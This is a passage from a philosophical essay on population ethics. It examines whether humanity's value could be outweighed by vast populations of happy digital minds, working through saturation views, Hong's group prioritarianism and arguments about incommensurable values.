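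Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that on this view a deeply happy life adds almost nothing if enough similar beings exist elsewhere, and we may never be able to find out whether they do. He points out that the Repugnant Conclusion also relies on enormous populations, so MacAskill can't dismiss this case because the numbers are unusual. Replying to a related objection in May, MacAskill suggested that we could think of all beings as parts of one collective person. What happens in other lives could then affect the value of mine, as earlier parts of my life affect the value of later ones. But memories and plans connect the parts of a life, and nothing comparable connects us to strangers in another galaxy.

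This is a serious weakness for someone who wants to preserve humanity, because whether our extinction was a great loss could depend on whether creatures in a distant galaxy felt much as we do. On Cohen's view, humanity has value as a particular thing, and that value would not depend on whether such creatures existed.

Infinite worlds make the problem worse. If every kind of experience already occurs infinitely many times, then on the simplest version of the theory, further experiences add no value, and neither replacing humanity nor preserving it makes any difference. Forethought's draft acknowledges that we may live in such a world. It suggests using infinitesimal differences to break ties, so that one more happy experience still makes the world very slightly better.

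Unaffected lives can also weaken a ceiling by making its effects harder to distinguish from simple addition. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many theories that don't simply add up value give the same verdicts as theories that do when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough. They argue that the actual unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter. On the average view, for example, a new life barely changes a vast population's average, so each new life with above-average welfare adds roughly the same small amount. A million such lives then add about a million times as much as one. If only welfare is being compared, the larger population can again outweigh the smaller one. A separate *H* of fixed size would be harder to outweigh, since each new life adds so little.

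### What justifies the ceiling and the map

Some critics reject the preference for variety. Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the principle behind this objection, strict Pareto, would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond their effects on welfare. Anyone who thinks humanity's existence has value of its own must agree with him. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on the forum post, suspects that people who prefer Variety are imagining that its inhabitants are less bored, although their welfare in the example already includes any effect of boredom. His suspicion is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show that variety has no value.

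Variety could matter without value having a ceiling. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value shouldn't grow logarithmically, so that each extra copy would add less but the total would have no limit. MacAskill doesn't address this directly in his May replies. The April draft argues that there is only so much of the landscape to light, and that some excellent and varied worlds are at least as good as any number of copies of a single happy life. It also defends the ceiling on the grounds that it avoids fanaticism.

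The intuition about copies supports a cap on the value of each type of experience more than a cap on the value of all types together. If there are infinitely many distant types and their caps don't shrink fast enough, new kinds of digital experience can keep adding value without limit. MacAskill avoids this by assuming that the caps have a finite total. A defender of human nature must also assume that the part of this total that digital minds can reach is less than *H*, and the case for variety doesn't support that assumption.

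Critics also dispute the shape of the landscape. Lammens calls the limit on barely good experiences ad hoc, since such experiences might come in more varieties than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the landscape reflects its designers' moral intuitions rather than independent facts. MacAskill largely accepts this. He treats types and distances as tools for describing which variety is worth having, and defends his assumptions by arguing that the resulting theory fits our considered judgements well.

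That is a reasonable way to do ethics, but it makes the theory less useful for settling this disagreement. People who think human love and art are irreplaceable could give them a large region with high caps, while people who expect digital minds to discover better things could make the human region tiny. Both groups would reach the conclusion they started with, and neither would have a reason from the formula to change its map.

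MacAskill considers suffering the strongest objection. If suffering saturates like happiness, more of a common kind of agony makes the world hardly any worse. In the grid example, 36 units of suffering in a corner lower the world's value by 3.6, but another 36 units of the same kind lower it by only about 0.19. It would therefore matter relatively little whether a billion more digital minds joined a vast population already in similar agony. A LessWrong commenter on *The Saturation View* thinks the theory would also make factory farming less bad than people often suppose.

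MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. He would reduce it by setting the limit on badness astronomically high, so that additional suffering would count for little only in extraordinary circumstances. In the May replies, he also suggests treating all suffering as a single type, so that varied tortures are no worse than the same amount of one torture. But that could make cheap suffering more common, because a new kind of agony would no longer count as a separate type.

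The alternative is to limit how much value happiness can add but not how much suffering can subtract. If happiness could add at most 10^12 units, 10^13 lives that each contained a tenth of a unit of suffering would be at least as bad as no lives at all, however happy they were otherwise. Humanity might eventually grow that large. The same would be true of 10^20 digital minds that each suffered only a hundred-millionth of a unit, so designers would have to remove almost all suffering before such a population could make the world better.

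## Giving priority to worse-off groups

A ceiling on digital welfare protects humanity only if humanity has some further value, *H*, to weigh against that welfare. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to argue against replacing humanity without relying on *H*. He thinks humanity may well have value beyond welfare, and that there may be duties not to replace it. But some people think that only welfare matters and that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Hong worries that such people could become a danger to humanity if their theory implied that they should replace it, so he looks for a theory of welfare that implies they should not.

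Ordinary prioritarianism can't do this, because ten happy newcomers always add more than one human does, even if their well-being counts for less. Soto (2024) explains in *Three Kinds of Prioritarianism* that Parfit based the extra weight for worse-off people on each person's absolute level of well-being. Hong instead gives the extra weight to worse-off groups.

### Three cases and a formula

In Hong's first case, two people are equally well off and equally qualified for a job, but one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think it would do more good to hire that person. In the second, two groups are equally well off now, but one used to oppress the other. It seems better to transfer some welfare to the group that was oppressed, even if total welfare stays the same.

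In the third case, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each per year. A shopping mall on the same land would kill the bears and give 1,000 people, who are already much better off, 1 extra unit each. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, yet building the mall seems worse.

Hong explains all three cases with one formula. Let *W*<sub>d</sub> be the total welfare of digital minds and *W*<sub>h</sub> that of humans. Overall good is

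*O* = *g*(*W*<sub>d</sub>) + *g*(*W*<sub>h</sub>),

where *g* is a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly. The more welfare a group has, the less a further unit adds. If *g* is the square root and the humans in the polar bear case already have a million units, the mall adds only about 0.5 to overall good, while the bears contribute about 22.

The cases support the formula less than they seem to. Many people would also hesitate to build a mall on the last site of a rare orchid, even though an orchid has no welfare. The reparations case seems to depend on one group having wronged the other. If a long drought had caused the same gap in past welfare, the formula would imply the same transfer, but far fewer people would think anyone owed it. Hong's explanation is simpler than one that appeals separately to biodiversity and justice, but it may leave out people's actual reasons for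 their judgments in these cases.

### How much humans would get

Suppose, as Hong does, that digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources as humans do. Humans receive *x* percent of all resources and have *x* units of welfare. Digital minds receive the remaining *y* percent and have 1,000*y* units. If *g* is the square root, the best division is the one that maximises

√(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100.

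The division is best when moving a little more to either side gains nothing. This happens when *y* = 1000*x*, so humans get about 0.1 percent. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01 percent, the share Shulman and Bostrom suggest in their compromise. With a natural logarithm, each side gets half.

Hong chose the square root for its simplicity, and other curves give very different answers. If *g*(*w*) = *w*<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* between 0 and 1, the ratio of the digital share to the human share is

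1000<sup>*p*/(1 − *p*)</sup>.

The ratio is a million when *p* is 2/3, a thousand when it is 1/2 and ten when it is 1/4. No function of this kind gives humans as much as half, but a bounded function can. One example is *g*(*w*) = *w*/(*w* + *c*), which reaches half its upper limit when a group has *c* units of welfare. The table shows the best human share for several curves, and how much overall good would fall if digital minds got everything instead.

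| *g*(*w*) | Best human share | Overall good lost without humans |
|---|---|---|
| √*w* | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| *w*<sup>1/4</sup> | 9% | 7% |
| ln(1 + *w*) | 49.5% | 22% |
| *w*/(*w* + 1) | 97% | 50% |
| *w*/(*w* + 1,000) | 67% | 4% |
| *w*/(*w* + 100,000) | 0 | 0 |

(The table uses ln(1 + *w*) because the plain logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make the loss of all human welfare infinitely bad.)

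When *c* is 1, digital minds come within a thousandth of their ceiling with only 3 percent of the resources, so humans can have the rest. When *c* is 100,000, humans could have at most 100 units, which would keep them on the first, almost straight part of the curve. There the formula behaves much like the total view, and humans get nothing, as they do whenever *c* is above about 3,270. So humanity's share depends on where the curve flattens, and we can't work that out from the three cases.

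The shape of the curve also determines how the human share changes if digital minds become more efficient. At a million times human efficiency, the human share falls to 0.0001 percent with the square root and stays at half with the logarithm. With the bounded curve and *c* = 1, it rises to 99.9 percent, because digital minds would need even less to approach their ceiling.

Using the square root gives humans very little protection. If the resources could support ten billion humans, overall good would be highest with about ten million. Losing those ten million would lower it by only one part in two thousand, so even a slight extra disadvantage to keeping humans could make replacement the better option. In Hong's series of 100 swaps, no humans would be kept, since replacing the last one raises overall good from about 315.6 to 316.2.

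### Why Hong doesn't count new groups as an improvement

The formula has an awkward consequence when the number of groups can change. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of welfare begins to oppress its bald members just enough to make them a separate group, and total welfare falls by one unit. One group then has 500 units and the other has 499. With the square root, overall good rises from about 31.6 to about 44.7. The formula implies that the oppression made the world better, which Hong calls ridiculous.

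Ordinary prioritarianism has a similar problem with individuals. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, compares a world of ten people who have 49 units of welfare each with a world of five people who have 100 each. The smaller population has more total welfare and everyone in it is better off, yet a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each person's welfare gets 70 for the ten people and 50 for the five. Some prioritarians reply that their theory compares only worlds with the same people. Francis argues that this won't help them if they also accept that adding good lives never makes the world worse.

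Hong avoids the problem by adopting the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. Following the model of person-affecting views, he favours making existing groups happy but is neutral about creating new happy ones. Splitting society into new groups through oppression is therefore not an improvement, but it isn't worse either, which Hong admits is unsavoury.

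Hong considers a weaker principle, on which the effect on groups is only one of several things that matter. That would let him condemn the oppression for lowering total welfare. But considering total welfare might also justify replacing humanity, and he chooses the strong principle partly to prevent this.

The strong principle has a high price. Hong distinguishes three worlds that people could bring about:

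1. Humans continue to live without digital super-beneficiaries.
2. Humans and super-beneficiaries live together.
3. Super-beneficiaries replace humans.

The third world still contains the human group, because humans existed earlier in its history. It therefore contains the same groups as the second world, and Hong can rank it as worse than the second. But the first world is incomparable with both of the others, so Hong's theory doesn't rank a future of flourishing humans above one in which digital minds have replaced them. The theory implies only that replacement is worse than sharing. If sharing were impossible, it would give no grounds for objecting to replacement.

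The principle also implies that creating super-beneficiaries wouldn't make the world worse even if it left the surviving humans destitute. Under the principle, creating a new group of digital minds who live in agony wouldn't make the world worse either, since worlds with and without that group are incomparable. Hong could make an exception for groups with bad lives, as some person-affecting theorists do for individuals, but he doesn't propose one.

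### Which groups count

How this theory ranks populations depends on how we divide them into groups. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and it ranks populations by total welfare if everyone belongs to a single group. Hong suggests that groups usually matter when their defining features help explain large differences in well-being. Race and gender can help explain such differences, and so could being a human or a super-beneficiary, but the number of hairs on someone's head can't.

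Hong doesn't think a group must be worse off to deserve special provision. The Cantonese-speaking minority in China might deserve its own schools and news channels even if its members are as well off as everybody else. Similarly, if a large population of digital minds were only as happy as humans, he thinks the human minority might deserve special provision, such as human recreation centres or planets fit for humans to live on.

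But people can belong to several of these groups at once. A Cantonese-speaking woman belongs to at least two, so adding up the value of every group would count her welfare more than once.

A critic could also propose a group made up of everyone with exactly Bob's level of well-being. Belonging to it trivially explains why its members are better or worse off than others. Hong replies that this group obviously doesn't matter, because nobody thinks the world gets better just because welfare moves to Bob's group. He compares his method to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. On that theory, whether a counterfactual is true depends on which possible worlds are most like ours, and we work out which similarities matter partly from the counterfactuals we already think are true. Hong thinks we should likewise decide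 which groups matter partly by asking which ways of sharing resources seem better.

That is a respectable way to build a theory, and it handles the case of Bob. But someone who thinks humanity should give way to digital minds can use the same method to deny that humans are a relevant group. Hong assumes that sacrificing humanity would be wrong and asks how a theory that counts only welfare could imply this. His theory can show people who share that assumption that their position is coherent, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

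Digital minds may also form more than one group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were 99 relevant kinds of digital mind, the logarithm would give humans 1 percent of resources instead of half. Hong argues that we couldn't make every new super-beneficiary its own group, because we would have to treat each one completely differently in social life. That seems right for individual minds, but designers could easily produce a hundred kinds with very different levels of welfare.

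Another problem arises when individuals move between groups. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* discusses a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation. Suppose two people with 21 and 31 units of welfare are born in one period, and a third with 11 in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 is born in the later period instead and everyone loses a unit, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. Under the theory, this is an improvement, although the same people exist and all are worse off.

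Hong's theory can go wrong in the same way. Suppose digital minds have 10,000 units of welfare and humans have 100. Adding the square roots of these totals gives an overall good of 110. Some emulations, with 100 units between them, then move into biological bodies and join the human group, while everyone loses 1 percent of their welfare. The digital total falls to 9,801 and the human total rises to 198, so overall good rises to about 113. The strong principle doesn't help, because the groups are the same in both worlds.

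### Ancient Egypt and the neglected masses

On Hong's view, how much good a benefit does can depend on the distant past. He imagines a world with only two groups, Egyptians and non-Egyptians, and one member of each, Asim and Brandon, who are equally well off. If a golden age in ancient Egypt gave Asim's group the greater total welfare, then on this view it is better to give a chocolate bar to Brandon than to Asim. The case of the happy hermit raised a similar problem for the average view.

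Hong thinks his own version is less troubling because it implies that giving chocolate to either man still makes the world better, and that a group's past welfare never makes its continued existence bad. He also thinks history should sometimes matter, because reparations are meant to compensate for past injustice.

This is a fair reply about chocolate, but counting past welfare could be dangerous for humanity. The calculations above assumed that both groups started with zero welfare. If past human welfare counts, the square root gives humans nothing more once they have had a thousandth of the welfare that all the available resources could give them. More than a hundred billion people have lived. If their lives were on average as good as future ones, digital minds should get everything unless the available resources could support more than about a hundred trillion further human lives.

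The objection that worries Hong most compares the Few, a handful of extremely well-off royals, with the Masses, an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living but whose total welfare is much greater. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few, whose life would be just okay. If *g* is concave enough, Hong's theory implies that creating the new royal is better.

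However, neither of the curves Hong uses is concave enough to cause this problem. With the square root, doubling the Masses' welfare adds more value the larger their total is. With the logarithm, doubling it always adds about 0.69, and the newcomer could add more only by having more welfare than all the existing royals combined. The problem arises with curves that flatten faster, such as the bounded one. Suppose *c* is 1,000, the Few have 1,000 units of welfare, and the newcomer would have 10. If the Masses are a billion people with 0.01 units each, creating the newcomer adds about fifty times as much value as doubling the Masses' welfare. So the curves on which humans could get most of the resources are also the ones on which the Masses can be neglected.

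Hong suggests measuring each group's welfare with Hurka's variable value view, so that a huge population of barely good lives would no longer count as a well-off group. Alternatively, he accepts the verdict, noting that humans are the Few relative to insects. Always favouring the Masses could require us to give everything to insects, and always favouring the Few could require us to give everything to super-beneficiaries. Hong considers his theory a reasonable middle ground and says that sacrifices must be made for human survival. This explains why someone who wants humans to survive might tolerate the verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict more plausible in itself.

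### Whether any of this is about human nature

The formula gives weight to the human group because it has less welfare than the digital one, and it would protect polar bears for the same reason. If humans had been the larger and happier group, the formula would have favoured digital minds. It also takes no account of what human welfare consists of. If Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus left people unable to reason but just as happy, they would contribute exactly as much to overall good as before.

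If emulations belong to the human group, the best use of that group's share is probably to run emulations and let biological humans die out, since welfare within each group adds up and emulations would produce more of it. The swamping argument then succeeds inside the group the theory was supposed to protect. To prevent this, Hong would have to put emulations in another group, even those that remember human childhoods and care about the same things as other people.

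A different account of what is good for a group might come closer to human nature. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, observes that people who seek reparations assume some notion of what is good or bad for groups, and concludes that a group's well-being may not always depend on that of its members. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* defends the view that the good of a species includes structures such as its social organisation, insofar as they support its members' welfare. On such a view, a humanity without families or shared projects could be badly off as a group even if its members were content.

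Some philosophers doubt that a group can have well-being, because groups are not conscious. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* argues that we shouldn't accept this requirement as currently stated. Hong's formula avoids the dispute by treating a group's welfare as the sum of its members' welfare. But then it is hard to see why fairness to the group should matter apart from fairness to its members. If humanity does have a good of its own, a defender of priority for worse-off groups could use that to explain why its loss matters. The defender would then be relying on something besides individual welfare, as defenders of *H* already do.

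## Treating the two values as incommensurable

A defender of human nature can also claim that a flourishing human future and a future of 10^20 happy digital minds are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, because human nature and digital welfare are such different kinds of value. Hong and some person-affecting theorists reach a similar verdict for a different reason, which is that the two worlds contain different groups or different people.

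Incommensurability is weaker than what people usually mean when they call something priceless. It runs in both directions, so calling humanity's existence incommensurable with digital welfare does not rank it above digital welfare. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses the example of friendship. People say that friendship and money can't be compared, but they would refuse to sell a friend and would happily pay to gain one, so they firmly rank friendship above money. Someone who would never give up humanity for digital minds, but would give up any number of digital minds for humanity, is giving humanity lexical priority.

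Feeling that nothing could replace humanity doesn't show that the two values are incommensurable either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin thought that people often mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. You may clearly prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Likewise, the end of humanity could be an irreplaceable loss even if the digital future were better.

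### One more digital life

Versions of the usual argument for incommensurability date back to the 1950s. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated it with someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two futures, it runs:

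1. The digital future is neither better nor worse than the human future.
2. Adding one happy digital life makes the digital future better than it was.
3. The digital future with the extra life is still not better than the human future.
4. Therefore the two original futures are not equally good.

The third premise is easy to believe, since one life in 10^20 seems too small a difference to settle whether humanity's end would be an improvement. But the argument only rules out the two outcomes being equally good. The first premise assumes that neither is better, and a supporter of the total view will reject it. So will anyone who thinks humanity's existence is worth 10^15 happy lives and no more.

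Another objection is that one future may be better even though we can't tell which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with cases in which ignorance is an unlikely explanation. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and neither tastes better to you, there is no hidden fact you could have missed. A hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written may also have positive evidence that neither is more talented. These answers don't apply well to the choice between humanity and digital minds, because nobody has the authority over the value of humanity that you have over your own tastes, and nobody has studied a digital civilisation.

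Chang also has an abstract version that doesn't rely on a judgement about any particular pair. Suppose that, among digital futures of every size, the smallest are worse than the human future, the largest are better, and adding two lives never turns a worse future into a better one. Then some futures in between are neither better nor worse than the human one. They can't be equally good either, because if a future with *n* lives were exactly as good as the human one, a future with *n* − 1 lives would be worse and one with *n* + 1 would be better, so adding two lives would turn a worse future into a better one. The argument supports a middle range of incommensurable futures, but it assumes that large enough digital populations are better than the human future, which is a problem for the defender.

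### Incomparable, on a par or indeterminate

Philosophers who accept that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal still disagree about how they are related. Raz thought such options are incomparable, and that we can say only how they are *not* related.

Chang thinks that besides being better than, worse than or equal to another thing, something can be on a par with it. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their creativity was too different to be equal. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that such a small change in one sculptor can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.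 If neither of them was more creative and they weren't equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument looks like the puzzle of the heap, which depends on the vagueness of a word. Chang replies that "comparable" may not be vague, since things don't seem to be more or less comparable in the way that people are more or less bald. She concedes that this reply may not be decisive.

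On Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If the human and digital futures are on a par, humans could rationally prefer the first and digital minds the second, without either side having overlooked anything.

Broome argues that incommensurability is just vagueness. For some people, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and it may likewise be neither true nor false that the digital future is better. His best-known argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, to which the Stanford entry reports many counterexamples. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) describes a model of value that allows for both. Broome has since added an argument based on the connection between what is better and what we ought to do, and he admits that two of his other arguments are inconclusive.

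Which of these readings is right matters to a defender of humanity. If the futures are incomparable or on a par, it is false that replacing humanity would be an improvement. If the comparison is only vague, the defender can say at most that this claim is neither true nor false. Other philosophers, including Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), reject incommensurability entirely. These three argue that, of any two things, one must be at least as tall, as red or as good as the other, and that the same holds for every other comparative.

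### How large a gain the relation can survive

A difference in kind doesn't by itself prevent two values from being ranked, though it is the obvious explanation for incommensurability. Chang argues that a "notable" instance of one value can almost always be compared with a "nominal" instance of another, as Mozart can with Talentlessi. The same seems true of human nature and digital welfare. A flourishing humanity is better than a single mildly contented digital mind, and 10^20 blissful digital minds are better than a few hundred miserable people whom the Stupid Virus has left unable to reason.

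In both of these comparisons, though, one side is pitiful. In the swamping argument, humanity keeps flourishing and only the digital population grows. So Chang's point doesn't prove that numbers alone would eventually make the digital future better, but it does remove the simplest reason for thinking they couldn't. In most familiar cases, a large enough improvement does make one option better. Chang accepts, for example, that two careers may be on a par until the salary of one rises far enough.

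Under limited incommensurability, the human future, including the welfare of the people in it, might, for example, be worth somewhere between 10^13 and 10^18 happy digital lives, with no figure in this range more correct than any other. A digital future with 10^15 such lives would then be neither better nor worse than the human one, and adding one more life would not change that. But a digital future with 10^20 lives would be better, because that is a hundred times the top of the range. As with a finite *H*, raising the top would keep the human future from being outweighed only until someone proposed a larger digital population.

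For humanity's value not to be outweighed by any number of digital lives, the range of acceptable weights for it must have no upper limit. One acceptable weighting might give humanity lexical priority or put a low cap on the total value of digital welfare, or the acceptable finite weights might increase without limit. The defender doesn't have to say that any of these weightings is correct, so the view is more modest than lexical priority. But someone who finds lexical priority absurd will ask why it counts as acceptable, and a defender who relies on ever-higher finite weights must explain why none is too high.

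Raz offers one possible explanation. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. Loyalty to humanity might work in the same way, so that anyone willing to say how many digital lives would outweigh human nature would not really be loyal. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. A digital mind that had never belonged to a human community would have no reason to treat the values as incommensurable. Raz's account is also about what loyal people must believe, and that belief could be false even if loyalty requires it.

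Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the value of two things is sometimes pointless. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she thinks you would ask what you owed to each of them, not which was worth more. In her view, when a comparison has no practical use, a claim about which thing is better is neither true nor false. That may be right about ranking every work of art, but it is harder to accept about replacing humanity, because people who had to decide would have an obvious use for knowing which future was better.

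### Imprecision and the thousand operations

Parfit hoped that a kind of incommensurability would help him avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined judges comparing two poets and a novelist for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but needn't be better than the Novelist. Parfit later called this relation imprecise equality, and thought it would hold even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were perfectly precise.

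Spectrum arguments need every step to be an improvement. If a larger population somewhere between the excellent lives and the drab ones is only imprecisely equal to the one before, it no longer follows that the last population is better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop this reply by suggesting that some populations are merely "almost better" than their predecessors. Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive, so a series of such steps need not end in a population that is better, or even almost better, than the first.

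A defender of human priority could use this reply for the woman whose neurons surgeons gradually replace. The defender would only have to claim that the larger group at the next stage would be no improvement, rather than that enough people at one stage are better than any number at the next. This needn't happen at a single operation. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks a whole zone of neighbouring populations may be on a par.

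However, the incommensurability has to persist no matter how large the next population gets. Otherwise a big enough population would be better, and the chain of improvements would continue. The Stanford entry traces this requirement partly to *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* (Handfield and Rabinowicz 2018). So the defender must say that 10^30 people with 41.3 percent of their neurons replaced would be no better than ten billion equally happy people with 41.2 percent replaced. This is only slightly less drastic than calling the larger population worse.

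Chang admits that parity this persistent is implausible in general, but she thinks it may be plausible in Parfit's sequence, where the break marks a change in the quality of people's lives. The woman's quality of life doesn't change in that way. Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis of such sequences. But, like lexical priority, vagueness wouldn't explain why the proportion of electronic neurons should matter so much.

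### How incommensurable gains absorb losses

Broome's complaint that neutrality is "greedy" is a more serious problem for incommensurability than it may first appear. If 10^15 happy digital minds replace humanity, this time violently, eight billion people die in terror. If we count this as being as bad as the loss of 10^11 happy lives, what remains is still worth more than 9.99 × 10^14 lives. That is well inside the earlier range of 10^13 to 10^18, so the outcome is not worse than the one in which humanity flourishes.

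If the same people had died in the same way and no digital minds had appeared, the outcome would clearly have been worse. On this view, the digital lives keep the massacre from making the outcome worse, even though they aren't valuable enough to make replacement an improvement. Even if the designers bungled the project and lost 98 percent of the digital lives, the result would still not be worse than the human future. A deontologist could condemn the killing, but not on the grounds that it led to a worse outcome.

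Removing the top of the range makes the greed worse. Suppose a future with 10^30 happy digital minds is still incommensurable with the human one. If we add 10^29 minds in agony, each with a life as bad as a happy one is good, the total is still 9 × 10^29. That is far above the bottom of the range, so this future isn't worse than the human one. Removing the top stops enormous amounts of digital happiness from counting in favour of replacement, as the defender wanted, but that happiness can still offset enormous amounts of suffering.

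### What people may choose

If people may choose an option only when it is at least as good as every alternative, they can't justify choosing either future. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, "maximization", which requires only that no alternative be better. Both futures meet this standard, so people may either keep humanity or replace it. On Chang's view, people may also choose either future if the two are on a par, but if they are incomparable, nothing can rationally justify choosing one over the other.

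Treating the two values as incommensurable gives humanity some protection, because nobody could then say that people who kept humanity had chosen the worse future or had a duty to make the better one. But nobody could say this of a government that chose to replace humanity either. If the comparison is vague, it may also be indeterminate which choices are permissible.

A series of permissible choices can also end badly. Suppose a council is planning the settlement of a distant planet and can revise its plan before anyone leaves Earth. Plan A is for a flourishing human society, and plan B is for 10^15 happy digital minds. The council starts with A and switches to B, which is permissible because neither is better. At the next vote, the only alternative to B is plan C, which has the same human society as A except that everyone is half as happy. If B and C are also incommensurable, the council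 may switch to C. It has then moved from A to something clearly worse, even though each switch was permissible. If someone then offers to restore plan A for a fee, the council should probably pay, which would leave it with its original plan and less money.

Nien-hê Hsieh replies that people who constantly switch between such options misunderstand what makes the options worth choosing. A career goes well only if someone sticks to it, and the same is surely true of a civilisation. Choosing an option may also change what people care about, so that the rejected option appeals less. These points explain why the council shouldn't change its mind every year, but they are less convincing if the votes are a century apart, since the people who vote for C may never have cared about B.

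Another solution from Broome is that choosing B over A also means choosing B over anything worse than A. So the council has already decided against C and should stick to that decision. It may change its mind, but only by repudiating its earlier choice. It would be irrational to endorse both choices at once. Again, this works best for a single person. Later generations often repudiate what earlier ones decided, and on Broome's account they could do so without being irrational, even though the series of choices left everyone worse off.

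Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can create a reason for one of them by committing ourselves to it. For example, a person who commits to a legal career gains a reason to remain a lawyer. This view helps people whose loyalty to humanity leads them to oppose replacing it, because their commitment could give them a reason that the values alone did not. But people who committed themselves to a digital future would gain the same kind of reason, and the view favours neither commitment.

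### Taking the sugar

Choices become even harder when chance determines which future comes about. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asks what to do when two prizes are on a par and adding a small bonus, the "sugar", to either one wouldn't make it better than the other. Here, the prizes are the two futures, the sugar is one extra happy life, and people must choose a programme before a fair coin toss.

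| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | Human future, plus one happy life | Digital future, plus one happy life |
| Programme Y | Digital future | Human future |

Each programme offers an even chance of either future, and X adds a happy life whatever happens, so X seems the obvious choice. Yet it is hard to say what makes X the better choice, because we know in advance that its result won't be better than Y's. If the coin lands heads, X leads to the slightly improved human future and Y to the digital one, and neither is better. If it lands tails, X leads to the slightly improved digital future and Y to the human one, and again neither is better.

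Hare thinks we should choose X, but philosophers haven't reached a consensus. Refusing the sugar would have the odd consequence that, whenever chance could lead two policies to different futures in this way, an extra benefit that one policy was certain to provide, such as a life saved, would give us no reason to prefer that policy. Taking the sugar is more sensible, but it means accepting that one gamble can be better than another even though neither result of the coin toss would give it a better outcome.

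Other puzzles are harder to resolve. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against incomparability in general by showing that, given some plausible background assumptions, anyone who believes in incomparable values must give up one of two principles. The first is that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. *Hard Choices Made Harder* likewise derives an impossibility result from Hare's puzzle.

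These puzzles arise in choices about careers and ice cream as well as the fate of humanity, so a defender of human nature doesn't have to solve them alone. Someone who already believes in incommensurable values has to deal with them anyway. But someone who adopts the idea only to block the swamping argument takes on serious new problems, and the resulting view still permits replacement.

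## Views on which the larger total does not settle what to do

The swamping argument's fourth assumption is that people should choose the better outcome. Under total utilitarianism, this holds without limit. Pummer objects in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that the theory could require people to allow enormous harm to everyone now alive so that the far future contains enough happy people. On several views, no one has such a duty, even if the digital future contains far more welfare.

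### Happiness that lacks a person

If humans never create the 10^20 digital minds, nobody exists who missed out and could complain. Bader develops a strong version of this thought in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*. He objects that the total view treats people as containers for happiness, and borrows the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's complaint that some theorists "deplore the situation where some happiness lacks a person". Bader thinks happiness matters because it is good for whoever has it, not because it improves the universe. He also denies that existing can be better for someone than never existing, so he thinks that when two populations differ in size, neither can be better than the other.

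Bader allows us to compare populations of the same size by adding up welfare, regardless of who the people are. A future with a trillion human lives would then be worse than one with exactly a trillion slightly happier digital lives. If the digital future had 10^20 lives instead, it would no longer be better. Nobody could match the numbers exactly in practice, so the theory would almost never favour replacing humans, but the reason would be the difference in population size rather than anything about humans.

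A defender of humanity can't repair this by adding *H*, because Bader rejects impersonal value. He argues that a theory with both personal and impersonal value would have no common unit for the two, and that it couldn't rank populations of different sizes, since these can't be compared in terms of what is good for people.

The weak version accepts both reasons to benefit particular individuals and impersonal reasons to produce well-being. *The Time Relative Account of Interests*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, holds that the first kind is sometimes stronger than the second when the amount of well-being is the same. Another view gives extra weight to people who will exist whatever we choose. Arrhenius, in *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, argues that views in this family either have counterintuitive implications of their own or are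 compatible with utilitarianism. If the extra weight is finite, a large enough digital population will outweigh it.

### Future humans are extra people too

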